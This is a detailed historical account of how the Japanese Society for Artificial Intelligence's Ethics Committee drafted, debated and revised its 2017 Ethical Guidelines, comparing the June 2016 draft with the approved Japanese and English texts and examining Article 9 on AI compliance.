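# How the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence drafted its 2017 Ethical Guidelines, and Koichi Hori's part in the work

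## The Ethics Committee and why it chose to write a code for researchers

On 28 February 2017 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the learned society of AI researchers in Japan, announced that its board had approved the JSAI Ethical Guidelines. The guidelines have nine articles on how members should conduct themselves, the last of which concerns the conduct of AI itself. The society's Ethics Committee wrote them under its chair, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. Koichi Hori, a former president of the society, was a member of the committee. The committee began work in 2014 and showed the public a ten-article draft code in June 2016.

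Japanese researchers often call this period the third AI boom. A lecture from AXIES (2020), an association of Japanese universities for information technology, describes three waves. The first began in 1956 and ended in disappointment. The second, in the 1980s and 1990s, was based on expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. It also ended in disappointment, and the lecture's example is Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project. The third, from 2006, came with machine learning on large amounts of data. Much of the Japanese public could follow this wave through board games. In October 2010, a program beat Ichiyo Shimizu, then holder of a women's title in shogi (Japanese chess), as part of a project by the Information Processing Society of Japan. The society declared the project finished in 2015 because it judged that programs had caught up with the top professionals.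 In March 2016, Google's AlphaGo beat a professional at go.

All nine members of the committee wrote *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics"; Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016), which began with a fatal Tesla crash in Florida, Microsoft's chatbot Tay praising Hitler, and the daily media talk of lost jobs. A group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had also been discussing AI and ethics since 2015, and the Cabinet Office started an advisory board on AI and society in May 2016. Matsuo and another committee member, Arisa Ema, sat on that board, according to the record of its September session (Cabinet Office, *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第４回）*, 2016).

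### The journal cover of January 2014

The committee's origin is somewhat disputed, because 2014 was also the year in which JSAI apologised for the cover of its journal. With the January issue, the *Journal of JSAI* became *Artificial Intelligence* and took on a new design. Matsuo, then the journal's editor-in-chief, and Kurihara conceded in *Announcement on name change and new cover design of the Journal* (2014) that the design might surprise readers. The cover showed a young woman with a broom and a thick cable plugged into her back. JSAI had hoped to attract new readers, according to the news report *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014). Ema, a scholar of science and technology studies, later recalled in Carnegie Council's *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema* that the journal had explained the figure as a vacuum cleaner in human form.

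Critics objected that the picture equated women with housework. On 9 January the society apologised for any offence and said the design was "not intended to discriminate against women" (quoted in a caption by the AFP photographer Tsuno, 2014, *JAPAN-SCIENCE-GENDER*). It then gave the critics space in the March issue, whose contents list includes a special feature on the dispute, introduced by Kurihara and Matsuo. In that feature, Ikeda and Yamasaki (2014) discussed the cover from the standpoint of visual representation studies in *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design*. A year later, in *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Osawa (2015) presented a new design and a summary of the opinions received.

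*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023) traces nearly all of the later work on ethics to this episode. The study of Japanese policy, which draws on official documents and three interviews with experts from the bodies that wrote Japan's AI principles, describes the first Japanese effort to codify AI ethics as "the direct result of a sexism debacle" at JSAI. According to the study, Ema successfully lobbied the society amid the backlash to set up the committee. It also criticizes the Guidelines for containing nothing on sexism or gender discrimination.

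The society's own account is different. In the statement that accompanied the Guidelines, Matsuo (2017) wrote that the committee had been exploring the relationship between AI research and society since 2014. Government agencies in Japan and abroad were debating the subject, and Matsuo thought the committee had a duty to lead the discussion at home because JSAI's members had the expertise. Matsuo and colleagues mention the cover only once in their joint article of 2016, in Hiromitsu Hattori's author biography, where they write that he became interested in AI and society through the public reaction to the "cover problem". The cover is also not among the topics in the minutes of the first meeting, which JSAI's *第１回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2016) dates to 15 December 2014, and Ema did not attend.

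The minutes are weaker evidence than they seem, because JSAI put them online only in June 2016, at about the same time as the draft code, and they are a summary by topic. Ema's absence from the first meeting also does not rule out earlier lobbying. Some of the evidence that the cover mattered comes from insiders. Ema told the Carnegie Council that the debate over it was why JSAI started to think about its social responsibility, and Hattori's biography supports this account. Matsuo and Kurihara, who had defended the design in print, both attended the first meeting. The cover therefore seems to have helped bring about the committee.

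The evidence that the cover led to the Guidelines themselves is much weaker. The Guidelines came more than three years later, and the reasons the committee gave for writing a code have nothing to do with the cover. The 2023 study treats the missing reference to gender as a failure to follow through, but the omission would also be expected if the members had other concerns by the time they wrote.

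### The nine members

JSAI's slides from the June 2016 conference, *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"), list nine people, five of them AI researchers and four from outside the field. The details below come mostly from the biographies in the joint article and the society's reports of its public sessions.

| Member | Post and field in 2016 | Documented activity |
|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo (chair) | University of Tokyo; web mining and deep learning | Edited the journal in 2012–13; organised the open discussion of 2015; presented the Guidelines in May 2017 |
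| Toyoaki Nishida | Kyoto University; conversational informatics | President of JSAI in 2010–11; panellist in 2015 and 2017 |
| Koichi Hori | University of Tokyo; AI tools that support creative work | President of JSAI in 2008–09; attended the first meeting; panellist in 2015 and 2017 |
| Hideaki Takeda | National Institute of Informatics; knowledge sharing and the Semantic Web | Argued in 2015 for attention to the ethics of designers |
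| Hiromitsu Hattori | Ritsumeikan University; multi-agent systems and social simulation | Co-founded AIR, a study group on AI and society |
| Satoshi Hase | Science-fiction novelist, often on near-future AI | Attended the first meeting; panellist in 2015 and 2017 |
| Makoto Shiono | Director at the consultancy Industrial Growth Platform; business strategy | Raised the gap between people who can and cannot use AI |
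| Arisa Ema | University of Tokyo; science and technology studies | Co-founded AIR; moderated the open discussion of 2017 |
| Katsue Nagakura | Freelance science writer, formerly a reporter at the business daily Nikkei | Wrote up the open discussion of 2016 with Ema; moderated that of 2017 |

Ema and Nagakura did much of the work of connecting the committee with people outside it. *Dialogue Platform and Value Synthesis for AI Ethics and Systems* describes a project Ema ran from 2015 to 2017 to bring AI researchers together with social scientists and humanities scholars. Ema also surveyed both groups, along with policy experts and the public. In May 2017, Ema and Nagakura organised a workshop on the ethical design guidance of the engineers' association IEEE, according to JSAI's *IEEE Workshop in Japan* (2017).

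The committee's membership changed a little. Kurihara and Hiroshi Yamakawa of the internet company Dwango took part in the first meeting and sat on the 2015 panel, but neither is on the 2016 list. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* names Taiyo Fujii as the committee's novelist, whereas the 2014 minutes and the 2016 list both name Hase.

### From the ethics of AI to the ethics of people

According to the minutes that JSAI published, the members agreed at their first meeting that their subject was the ethics of the humans who use and develop AI, and that "the ethics of AI" was the wrong name for it. They reasoned that an AI that could truly design itself was far off, and that nobody yet knew how to build one. Still, they warned themselves that experts tend to underestimate their own technology. They were sure that AI would become part of society's infrastructure, so they thought it better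 to debate the issues early, while there was time. They wanted to discuss whether the field should set limits, as genetics had done with human cloning, and they gave weapons as a possible case.

The same minutes record a remark that society, not researchers alone, forms ethical views. This conflicts somewhat with a code written by researchers for researchers, and the members seem to have dealt with the problem by putting their questions to an audience.

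They did so on 1 June 2015 in Hakodate, at the society's annual conference. The hall was full, according to JSAI's *第3回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2016), and Matsuo put three questions to the panel. One was whether AI would increase or reduce the number of jobs. The panellists more or less agreed that the mix of jobs would change but work would not disappear. Shiono expected people to do less work that counts towards GDP and more vegetable gardening and volunteering, and Nishida expected demand for university professors to collapse.

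They disagreed about regulation. Takeda and the society's president, Matsubara, held that AI should not or could not be regulated. Hattori favored regulating visible risks, and Hase could accept limits on risky systems until society was ready for them. Nishida wanted humans to keep the final say in judging people and in important decisions about society. Shiono distrusted the question, arguing that regulation always reflects the aims of whoever regulates and that regulators might keep using AI while everyone else had to stop.

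The third question to the panel was what mattered most for a member of an ethics committee. Takeda's answer comes closest to the later code. Takeda argued that self-designing AI would not appear for the next twenty years or so, which meant that every AI would have a designer and that the ethics of designers needed thought. Nishida wanted the society to write down the merits and drawbacks of AI in concrete terms and share them. Hori sat on the panel, but the published report has no answer from Hori to any of the three questions. In 2015 the society's journal published a report on the committee's activities in volume 30, number 3, and a two-page account of the Hakodate session in number 6.

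At the open discussion in May 2017, Matsuo recalled that the members had debated what AI ethics was but could not reach a common conclusion (JSAI, 2017). Even the definition of AI was hard to settle. They therefore agreed to start a project on ethics that could serve as a basis for their discussion, and the draft code followed.

The 2016 slides add a more tactical motive. Forecasts of technical progress varied widely, and the boom had made AI attractive to people with something to promote. The committee feared that someone outside the field would issue "three laws of AI" without much thought. The phrase alludes to the novelist Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm humans, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. The members did not want ethics to become a tool for politics or marketing. But they also saw that JSAI would lose its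 influence over the debate if it stayed quiet until it had settled its definitions. The slides JSAI published describe a code of ethics for researchers as "one concrete form" whose merits people could then argue about.

This was a sensible way out of the deadlock, because one can ask researchers to be honest and respect privacy without first defining intelligence. It was also within the society's remit, since a learned society can reasonably address its own members but has little standing to make rules for anyone else. The drawback was that a code of this kind offers little guidance to the companies and governments that use AI. The committee presented the text as provisional. JSAI's draft, *人工知能研究者の倫理綱領(案)* (2016), opens with a notice that its purpose was to gather opinions and that it was not the society's official view.

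### The joint article of September 2016

Three months after the draft appeared, the nine members explained their thinking at length in the society's journal. A footnote describes the article as an opinion on which the committee had more or less agreed. Matsuo and colleagues sorted the issues into four groups:

- the risks of AI itself, including the "singularity" (a point after which technology advances explosively) and the public's fears
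- the ethics of the people who use and develop AI
- the effects on jobs and education
- law, intellectual property, social norms and the shape of society

Almost all the experts on the committee were sceptical of the first group of concerns. Popular books on the subject centre on an intelligence that rewrites itself and escapes human control, and nobody in 2016 had a workable method for building one. The article cites well-known researchers abroad who were tired of the topic, including Andrew Ng, who compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But the members acknowledged that experts have misjudged their own technologies before and that nobody can prove the danger is zero. They also found some technical work convincing, such as Google researchers' analysis of how a system can go wrong when given a badly specified goal, and research on keeping a learning system from resisting interruption.

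The committee members' greater and more immediate concern was people. Their first example was the police in Dallas, who in July 2016 killed a barricaded suspect with a bomb on a remote-controlled robot. The members acknowledged that this was hardly AI, but it led them to discuss military use, and they suggested that Japan might take a position as a country of peaceful AI. They wrote more about their second example, conversational systems, which they thought had received too little attention. People readily become attached to anything that converses with them, so a good enough system could induce them to buy things, do wrong or fall in love. The members cited a television documentary about a man in China who had fallen in love with the chatbot Xiaoice and could not stop using it. They asked how far one should respect a person's will once technology can steer it.

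The members wrote in the article that it was still hard to say what values people who work with AI should hold, but that those people should at least have a proper sense of ethics. They saw the draft code of June 2016 as a first step towards that.

They were less worried about employment. They preferred the consultancy McKinsey's finding that machines take over tasks more than whole occupations, and pointed to station staff, who kept their jobs when automatic gates took over punching tickets. On law they mostly raised questions, such as who owns a picture that an AI has painted or a model trained on other people's data, and whether people might need a right to be overlooked if cameras can catch every trivial traffic offence.

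In the conclusion, Matsuo and colleagues admitted that they had long wished for "three laws of AI" as simple and clear as Asimov's for robots, but the issues were too many and too varied to fit into such laws.

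## The June 2016 draft and what the consultation said about it

The committee took version 3.1 of the draft code to the annual conference on 6 June 2016. It had a four-paragraph preamble and ten articles, some of them several sentences long. According to its opening notice, the draft was not yet the official view of JSAI.

The preamble is much less tentative. Its last paragraph says that the code should apply to all AI researchers and developers, who swear to keep it. That would include people who had never joined the society, and JSAI could not hold them to an oath. The preamble that JSAI approved in 2017 asks the society's members to try to follow the text.

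In the preamble, the committee reasons from two properties of AI, its generality and its potential autonomy. Because of them, AI may affect people in areas its makers could not have foreseen, and it may do harm whether or not they intended any. The committee concluded that AI researchers and developers, as members of a highly specialised profession, should act ethically, by their own conscience and good sense. They should also affirm that nothing humans create may damage human happiness. This argument has a gap, since a good conscience is little protection against effects that nobody can foresee. Checking results afterwards and repairing the damage would help, and the committee put those duties in Articles 5 and 8.

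The preamble also states that nobody may pick out one part of the code to justify their conduct, because the articles form a basis for ethical judgment only as a whole. It further states that researchers should treat people without expert knowledge with respect and imagination, and keep paying attention to how society judges their work.

### The ten articles

In JSAI's draft, AI researchers and developers had these duties:

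1. Contribution to humanity: contribute to peace, safety, welfare and the public interest, protect basic human rights and respect cultural diversity. As experts, they must eliminate threats to human safety when they design, develop or operate AI.
2. Sincere conduct: behave so that society can trust them, make no false or unclear claims, and explain the technical limits and problems of AI systems scientifically.
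3. Fairness: do not discriminate by race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation, disability or the like. They must recognise that AI may create new inequalities, and do their best to let everyone use it on equal terms.
4. Continuous self-improvement: keep studying and raise their own abilities.
5. Verification and warning: check the results of the AI they have developed and warn society of potential dangers.
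6. Enlightening society: improve public understanding of what AI can and cannot do, and argue for what they believe to be right when society has a mistaken view of AI.
7. Compliance with laws: obey the regulations on research and development, and respect intellectual property, contracts and agreements. If they judge on ethical grounds that current law does not fit the technology, they must take responsibility as experts for their actions and the results.
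8. Respect for others: do no harm to other people's information or property, and never use AI with the intention of harming anyone, directly or indirectly. Unauthorised access to systems or data counts as harm. They should repair any harm they cause by accident, or reduce it if repair is difficult.
9. Respect for privacy: use personal information only for the purpose for which they collected it, unless the person consents, and keep confidential what they learn from operating AI.
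10. Accountability: on discovering that someone is misusing AI, demand an explanation and, if it is not a legitimate one, take steps to prevent the misuse. Those who discover or report misuse must not suffer for it.

Much of this would suit any engineering society. Article 9 is unusual because it requires "systems containing AI", as well as the people who make them, to respect privacy, and it is the only part of the draft that gives a machine a duty.

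The second sentence of Article 7 is ambiguous. It could permit people to break an outdated law if they accept the consequences, or it could mean that researchers remain responsible for what they do even where the law is out of date. It would therefore have given little guidance to a researcher in a real conflict with a regulation.

Article 10 places the heaviest demands on individuals. An academic who published a learning method and then found a company misusing it would have had to question the company and, if its answer was poor, stop the misuse. The committee did not explain how one person could do that. The sentence on whistle-blowers rules out any disadvantage to them but makes nobody responsible for preventing it.

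The 2023 study of Japanese policy criticizes the Guidelines for containing nothing on gender discrimination. Article 3 of the committee's June 2016 draft included sex in its list of prohibited grounds for discrimination. If the later text omits the subject, the reason cannot be that nobody on the committee had thought of it.

The draft has no article on weapons, although the members had raised them at their first meeting. Article 8 prohibits using AI with the intention of harming others, which, taken literally, would exclude a good deal of military work. The members do not seem to have drawn that conclusion. In their joint article in JSAI's journal three months later, they called for early international discussion of military use and did not suggest that their draft had settled the matter for researchers. The draft also has nothing specific on conversational systems, the members' other main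 worry in the journal article.

### The open discussion of 6 June 2016

Matsuo and the philosopher Shun Tutiya spoke at the session, and Matsuo later called Tutiya "one of the panelists", so there were others. In the slides that introduced the committee, its mission was to clarify the good and bad effects of AI on society, share the results with the public and debate them. According to the slides JSAI published, Matsuo then asked the audience to judge the merits of a code for researchers, using the draft as the example. This question was broader than whether each article was worded correctly, because the audience could have answered that the society should not have a code at all.

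Tutiya, who worked at a national body for university reform and academic degrees, thought it had to have one. His talk was titled "'The Ethics of AI'?", and JSAI also published its two slides. In them, he started from the claim that AI researchers may not yet talk about the ethics of AI, and he gave two reasons for it.

The first was that researchers had not decided what responsibility they had to society for the results of their research. Until they had, they were in no position to tell others how AI should behave or how people should use it. A learned society settles that responsibility by adopting a code of ethics, so a code was essential.

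Tutiya's second reason was that AI researchers are only one part of a society that has AI in it. Knowing how to build a system gives them no special authority over how everyone else should live with it. But they are citizens too, and a code lets them show publicly that they understand the ethics citizens share and are willing to explain what they know in a way others can understand. Tutiya again concluded that the society could not do without one. Tutiya added that researchers needed to declare for themselves that they were not a cult, and took as the model the Hippocratic oath, the ancient pledge by which doctors bind themselves to treat patients well.

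The first reason is stronger. If the problem is that researchers have not settled their responsibility, settling it solves the problem, and the word "yet" in Tutiya's claim makes sense. The second reason describes a permanent condition, because researchers will still be one group among many after they adopt a code. A code can therefore earn them a hearing but not the right to speak for society. It is also less clear that they need a written code to earn that hearing, since they could show good citizenship by how they behave. Tutiya would presumably reply that the public cannot see how researchers behave in the laboratory and needs something it can read.

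The committee had also chosen to address the ethics of people, but mainly because self-designing AI was so far off. Tutiya's objection was about standing, and it would hold even if such an AI were close. The members did not keep to the restriction for long. Their joint article in JSAI's journal discusses the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether one may kill one person to save several. It proposes that a stable society should rank the safety of uninvolved bystanders above the number of lives saved. But it ends by calling for many more scholars from the humanities and social sciences to join the debate, which is close to Tutiya's second point.

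### Tutiya's criticisms of the draft

Tutiya's second slide turned to what researchers should decide now. The main purpose of a code, on this view, was to show that AI research and development takes place within society. Tutiya tested the draft against that purpose by sorting its articles into two groups:

| Kind of duty | Articles of the draft |
|---|---|
| Duties consistent with the ethics of any citizen | 8 (respect for others), 7 (compliance with laws), 9 (privacy), 3 (fairness) |
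| Duties of an expert in AI | 2 (sincere conduct), 5 (verification and warning), 6 (enlightening society), 10 (accountability), 4 (self-improvement) |

The committee had mixed the two kinds, putting fairness third and the other duties of a citizen near the end. Tutiya also noted overlaps and confusion among the duties of experts. The slide gives no examples, but Articles 2 and 6 both require researchers to explain the limits of AI, and Articles 5 and 10 both deal with dangers discovered after the work is done. Tutiya's summary of Article 2 includes keeping contracts, which is in Article 7 of the published draft.

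Tutiya put Article 1, the contribution to humanity, in neither group and gave no reason. It may not fit either one, because ordinary citizens have no duty to remove threats to the whole of humanity and AI researchers have no training in doing so.

Another criticism was that the draft needed what Tutiya called a "meta-clause", an article that commits researchers to keep the code and to make others keep it. The oath in the preamble commits them to keep it, but nothing in the draft commits them to make others do so. The committee had not said who would decide that someone had broken the code, or what would happen then. This would be a serious omission if the code was meant to work like the Hippocratic oath, which belongs to a profession that can discipline its members. It mattered less because the committee seems to have intended the code mainly as a declaration of good intentions. Matsuo wrote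 in February 2017 that there was no immediate plan to check papers or research projects against the Guidelines.

Tutiya also thought the code could be reorganized around what is distinctive about AI. The slide lists the distinctive nature of the product and then, in English, "the machine question", which is philosophers' term for whether a machine can have moral duties or be owed any. The ten articles hardly address that question, apart from the odd wording on privacy in Article 9. The approved Guidelines include an article on the conduct of AI, but Matsuo does not trace it to Tutiya in his statement.

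Tutiya's last and most practical piece of advice was that the society should not declare what it cannot do, and should work out the details in separate guidelines for action. Tutiya did not say which articles went too far. Article 10 is an obvious candidate, and so is the demand in Article 1 that researchers "must eliminate" threats to human safety. In the approved text, JSAI asks members to "try to" eliminate them. Tutiya recommended this kind of change, though others may have too.

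When Matsuo explained the Guidelines in February 2017, he left out the criticisms, including Tutiya's view that the draft was confused and incomplete. He quoted Tutiya as saying that the public worries about what AI researchers might do, that researchers should first make clear "they are not mad scientists", and that the society deserved praise for issuing such a text. The quotation is probably a paraphrase, since a Korean translation of JSAI's statement gives it as a comment "to the effect" of these words from an unnamed panellist. It is broadly consistent with the remark about cults on the slide.

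### The press, and the comments from the hall and online

Newspapers covered the draft before the society published it. On 6 June, the day of the session, *Nikkei* reported in a headline that the draft code for AI development strongly called for safety. The nine members mentioned the story in a footnote to their article in JSAI's journal, and added that the public broadcaster NHK and many other outlets had covered the draft. The headline was accurate about Article 1 but lopsided, because most of the draft is about honesty, fairness, the law and other people's data. The press was interested in safety that week. Two days later *Nikkei* reported that Google had given AI an "emergency stop button" to prevent it from running out of control. That story was about the research on interruptible learning systems that the members found convincing.

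The committee opened its website on the day of the conference session and posted the draft the next day, 7 June, so the audience could discuss the text before it was online. The slides followed on 9 June. According to the notices on the site, JSAI published a report of the session on 30 June, with replies to the comments it had collected in the hall. It also invited comments online after the conference. In the joint article, which the journal accepted on 22 August, the members still planned to consider a range of opinions before finalising the text as a code.

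The content of the comments is much harder to establish. The replies of 30 June should be the best record of the comments from the hall, and the joint article lists a forthcoming account of the session by Ema and Nagakura in volume 31, number 6 of JSAI's journal. Both are hard to find today. Matsuo's statement mentions only "various comments" at the conference and then feedback online, with no figure for either. JSAI posted no notices on the site between 30 June 2016 and the approval of the Guidelines on 28 February 2017, so it announced no replies there to the people who wrote in online. Tutiya's slides are therefore the most detailed criticism of the draft on record, but they come from an invited speaker who supported the project, so they are a poor guide to what the rest of the audience thought.

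The committee also consulted specialists in ethics and the editorial committee of the society's journal, but accounts differ on when. In the English version of the statement, Matsuo mentions their comments before the revised draft of December 2016, as if they had helped to shape it. In the Korean translation, the committee revised the text after comments from the conference and the internet, settled the new draft in December, and then consulted the specialists and editors again before the final changes. The Korean version is more likely, because it is more precise about the steps and fits what Matsuo told the open discussion of May 2017. According to JSAI's report, he said that feedback from the editorial board and the society's board of directors led to the text published that February. If that is right, the public's comments went into the December draft, and the specialists and editors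 influenced the changes made after it.

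## From draft to approved Guidelines, and the addition of Article 9

The Ethics Committee finalized the revised draft in December 2016. According to JSAI's timeline, the committee took its proposal to the society's board on 23 January 2017, and the board approved the Guidelines on 28 February. JSAI published them that day with a statement by Matsuo and added an English version on 3 May. A Korean translation by South Korea's institute for bioethics policy followed in September.

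The timeline has no entry for the revised draft, so readers can compare only the first text and the last. Matsuo's statement shows that in December the committee still called its draft a code of ethics. The milder title "guidelines" came later. If the Korean account of the sequence is right, ethics specialists and the journal's editorial committee were sending in comments at about that time.

### The two texts compared

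In the June preamble, the committee worried about harm that researchers neither intended nor foresaw. In the approved preamble, it expected AI to make people's lives much richer and mentioned only misuse and abuse as possible sources of harm. It cut the sentence saying that nothing humans create may damage human happiness, and the warning against quoting one part of the code to justify one's conduct. It added that researchers must listen to society, learn from it humbly and keep developing their own ethical views.

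The table follows the Japanese text of the Guidelines that JSAI published and compares it with JSAI's draft of June 2016.

| Approved article | What it asks | Change from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | Contribute to peace, safety, welfare and the public interest; protect human rights and dignity; respect cultural diversity; try to eliminate threats to human safety | Draft Article 1, with dignity added and "must eliminate" weakened |
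| 2. Compliance with laws | Respect regulations, intellectual property and agreements; do no harm to other people's information or property; do not use AI with intent to harm | Draft Articles 7 and 8, without the clause on laws that do not fit the technology, the ban on unauthorised access or the duty to repair unintended harm |
| 3. Privacy | Respect privacy when using and developing AI; handle personal information as the law requires | Draft Article 9, without the consent rule, the duty of confidentiality or the mention of AI systems |
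| 4. Fairness | Be fair in developing and using AI; recognise that it may cause inequality; take care not to discriminate in development; try to let everyone use AI equally | Draft Article 3, without the list of grounds of discrimination |
| 5. Safety | Recognise a responsibility for the safety and control of AI; pay attention to safety, controllability and necessary confidentiality; try to inform and caution users | New |
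| 6. Sincere conduct | Earn society's trust; make no false or unclear claims; explain the limits and problems of AI scientifically | Draft Article 2, with a reminder of how much AI affects society |
| 7. Responsibility to society | Check the results of one's AI and warn society of potential dangers; try to prevent misuse and to protect people who discover or report it | Draft Articles 5 and 10, without the duty to demand an explanation from whoever misuses AI |
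| 8. Dialogue and self-improvement | Try to deepen public understanding; learn from society through constant dialogue; improve one's own abilities and support others who want to do the same | Draft Articles 4 and 6, without the duty to correct society's mistaken views |
| 9. Request that AI comply with the ethics | An AI must be able to keep the Guidelines as members do in order to become a member of society or something like one | New |

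The new order closely follows the slide, published by JSAI, on which Tutiya had sorted the draft's articles into two groups. The duties of a citizen became Articles 2 to 4 of the Guidelines and the duties of an expert became Articles 6 to 8, both in nearly the same order as on the slide. The contribution to humanity, which Tutiya had put in neither group, stayed at the front. In his statement, Matsuo does not credit Tutiya with the arrangement, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is also the best evidence that the consultation affected the structure of the text.

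### Reasons for the changes

Tutiya's advice that the society should not declare what it cannot do would explain several of the changes in wording. The articles now apply to "members of JSAI" instead of the draft's "AI researchers and developers". Members now only try to ensure that whistle-blowers come to no harm, since none of them could guarantee it. But they must still respect the law, do no harm to other people's property and warn society of dangers in their own AI.

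Tutiya had wanted to add to the oath, but the committee weakened it, and members now only try to act with the Guidelines in mind. No one asked for this change in the recorded comments.

The article on educating the public changed more than any other that survived. In June 2016 researchers were to enlighten society and to argue with it when it was wrong, but under the approved Article 8 they learn from it. The committee had changed the description of its own mission in the same way. On JSAI's slides of June 2016, the mission began with clarifying the effects of AI. In the statement of February 2017, Matsuo (2017) put understanding the various voices in society and learning from the public first. Tutiya's slide lists the duty to enlighten society without complaint, and no other recorded comment mentions it. Danit Gal, who chaired the outreach committee of the IEEE's initiative on AI ethics,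 praised the change at the open discussion of May 2017, saying that it was what made the Guidelines unique, according to JSAI's summary.

There is no recorded reason for the article on safety either. Controllability was being debated in Japan at the time. A group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which shared several experts with the committee, also included safety and controllability in its draft principles of 2017. It is unknown whether either body influenced the other. Someone who helped to write the ministry's principles said in an interview for *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* that computer scientists in the group thought humans would be unable to control future AI, while legal scholars insisted that they must. JSAI's wording avoids that dispute by requiring members only to recognise their responsibility and pay attention to the matter.

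The reasons for two of the deletions are also unknown. The clause on laws that do not fit the technology was ambiguous, and removing it took away a possible excuse for breaking the law. Deleting the duty to repair unintended harm is harder to defend. People can usually reduce the damage they have caused, so Tutiya's advice about impossible promises hardly applies. Tutiya had suggested putting details in separate guidelines for action. The committee removed many of the details, including the rule on consent, but attached no such document to the approved text.

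### Sex and the list of grounds

*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* correctly says that neither the Japanese nor the English text mentions sexism or gender discrimination, but its criticism omits that the committee removed the word "sex" from a draft.

The committee also removed race, nationality, religion, occupation and disability, so nothing suggests that it singled out sex. JSAI gave no reason for the removal. The committee may have thought that a general rule would cover every case, and the approved Article 4 does cover sex discrimination in the development of AI. Tutiya's slide contains no criticism of the list.

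The critics have a better argument about the article's scope, which narrowed between the draft and the Guidelines. The draft required researchers to be fair at all times and not discriminate, while the Guidelines require them to be fair "in the development and use" of AI and to take care not to discriminate in development. The draft's rule could plausibly have applied to a learned society choosing a picture for its journal. The approved rule hardly could, because a magazine cover is neither a use of AI nor a step in developing it. This is a strange result, even if nobody intended it, because the 2014 cover had probably helped to bring about the committee.

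### The English version

*The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, the English version of May 2017, is stricter than the Japanese text in several places. Many of the differences match the wording of the June draft.

| Point | June 2016 draft | English version | Approved Japanese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the text | Swear to comply | "shall undertake and comply" | Try to act by it |
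| Threats to human safety | Must eliminate | "need to eliminate" | Try to eliminate |
| Limits of AI systems | Have a duty to explain | "are obliged to explain" | Explain |
| Whistle-blowers | Must not suffer | "there shall be no loss suffered" | Try to ensure that they do not suffer |
| AI as a "resource" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection of dignity | No | No | Yes |

A translator would be unlikely to restore the draft's "resource" by accident, though carelessness might explain "need to" in place of "try to". The translators may have worked from a version between the two Japanese texts, probably the revised draft of December. The English version of Matsuo's statement describes the December text as the one the board approved. The Korean translation published by JSAI has both "strive to eliminate" and the reference to dignity, so its translators clearly had the final text.

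If this is right, the committee had already written the safety article and Article 9 and dropped the list of grounds by December. Much of the softening would then have come from the specialists, the editors or the directors. But the evidence is indirect, and someone might have translated the June draft into English first and then reused passages that seemed unchanged. Either way, the English version that foreign readers have been reading is firmer than the document the board approved.

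The closing clause also differs. In the Japanese version, the committee meets when necessary to interpret or review the Guidelines, and needs the board's approval. The English version instead requires approval from "the committee", which would allow it to approve its own changes.

### What Article 9 requires

The Japanese text of Article 9 says that an AI must be able to comply with the Guidelines to the same standard as a member of JSAI if it is to become a member of society, or something equivalent. This places no duty on the AI systems of 2017, since nobody was proposing to make them members of society. The committee made the ability to comply necessary for membership but did not say that it was sufficient. It also did not specify who would judge whether an AI met the standard, or what membership would bring.

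The English version begins "AI must abide by the policies described above" and puts the condition at the end, so a hurried reader could mistake it for an order to all AI. The English also omits the words "be able to", so it requires an AI to comply, while the Japanese requires it to be able to comply.

The standard is odd when applied to a machine. Members of the society are only required to try to eliminate threats to human safety, so an AI that tried and failed would also meet the standard. When the committee made the articles less demanding for people, it made them less demanding for AI too. It can hardly have wanted that, and the oversight suggests that the committee never expected anyone to use Article 9 as a practical test.

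Matsuo's explanation supports this reading. He wrote that the article was meant to start a discussion about what it means to be a member of society, and what it would mean for an AI to comply with ethical guidelines. He pointed to talk in the EU of giving robots legal personhood. He also thought Japanese people could easily picture an AI as a member of society because they had grown up with Astro Boy and Doraemon, the robot heroes of two popular comics.

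Matsuo called the article "reflexive", meaning that the Guidelines also apply to what people make by following them, and compared it to Asimov's laws. The comparison is loose, because Asimov's robots must obey their laws whatever their standing in society, whereas Article 9 applies only to an AI that is a candidate for membership. According to JSAI's detailed report, Matsuo said at the open discussion in May 2017 that high-level AI did not yet exist but should abide by the Guidelines once researchers created it.

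### Where the idea may have come from

The June draft already required systems containing AI to respect privacy. The committee moved this requirement from the privacy article to the new Article 9, which extended it to cover all the other articles. This replaced an unconditional duty on existing systems with a condition for future ones. The committee may have made the change because someone noticed that a program cannot have a duty in the ordinary sense.

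The members had also discussed an "artificial person". In their joint article in JSAI's journal, they suggested that a self-driving car's AI might one day have a legal status of its own, alongside natural persons and legal persons such as companies. Such AIs might then compete on safety as companies compete on profit. They noted that Jerry Kaplan had made the same argument in a book. The phrase "or something equivalent" in Article 9 would suit such an entity, which would have a recognised place in society without being human.

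Tutiya's slide is another candidate. First, it mentions "the machine question", a term that the philosopher Minao Kukita discussed in *人工知能の倫理：何が問題なのか* ("The Ethics of AI: What Is the Problem?"), a report to the ministry's panel in November 2017. The term is the title of a 2012 book by David Gunkel, who modelled it on the question of the moral standing of animals and also challenged the division between those who have duties and those to whom others owe them. Article 9, however, deals only with the duties of machines. Second, the slide includes a proposed clause on making others keep the code. Article 9 comes at the end, where such a clause would naturally go, and it is about compliance with the rest of the text, though by machines.

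No source says that any of these led to Article 9. They are compatible with one another, and a committee that had wished for "three laws of AI" would have needed little encouragement to add the article.

### Objections to Article 9

According to JSAI's report, Gal raised two objections at the open discussion in May 2017. She argued that people build AI in their own image and expect it to be as accountable as a human, even though they do not yet fully understand human intelligence. She also suggested that if the Guidelines recognised AI as a member or quasi-member of society, the society should consider AI's rights and obligations. The committee did not seem to have discussed this.

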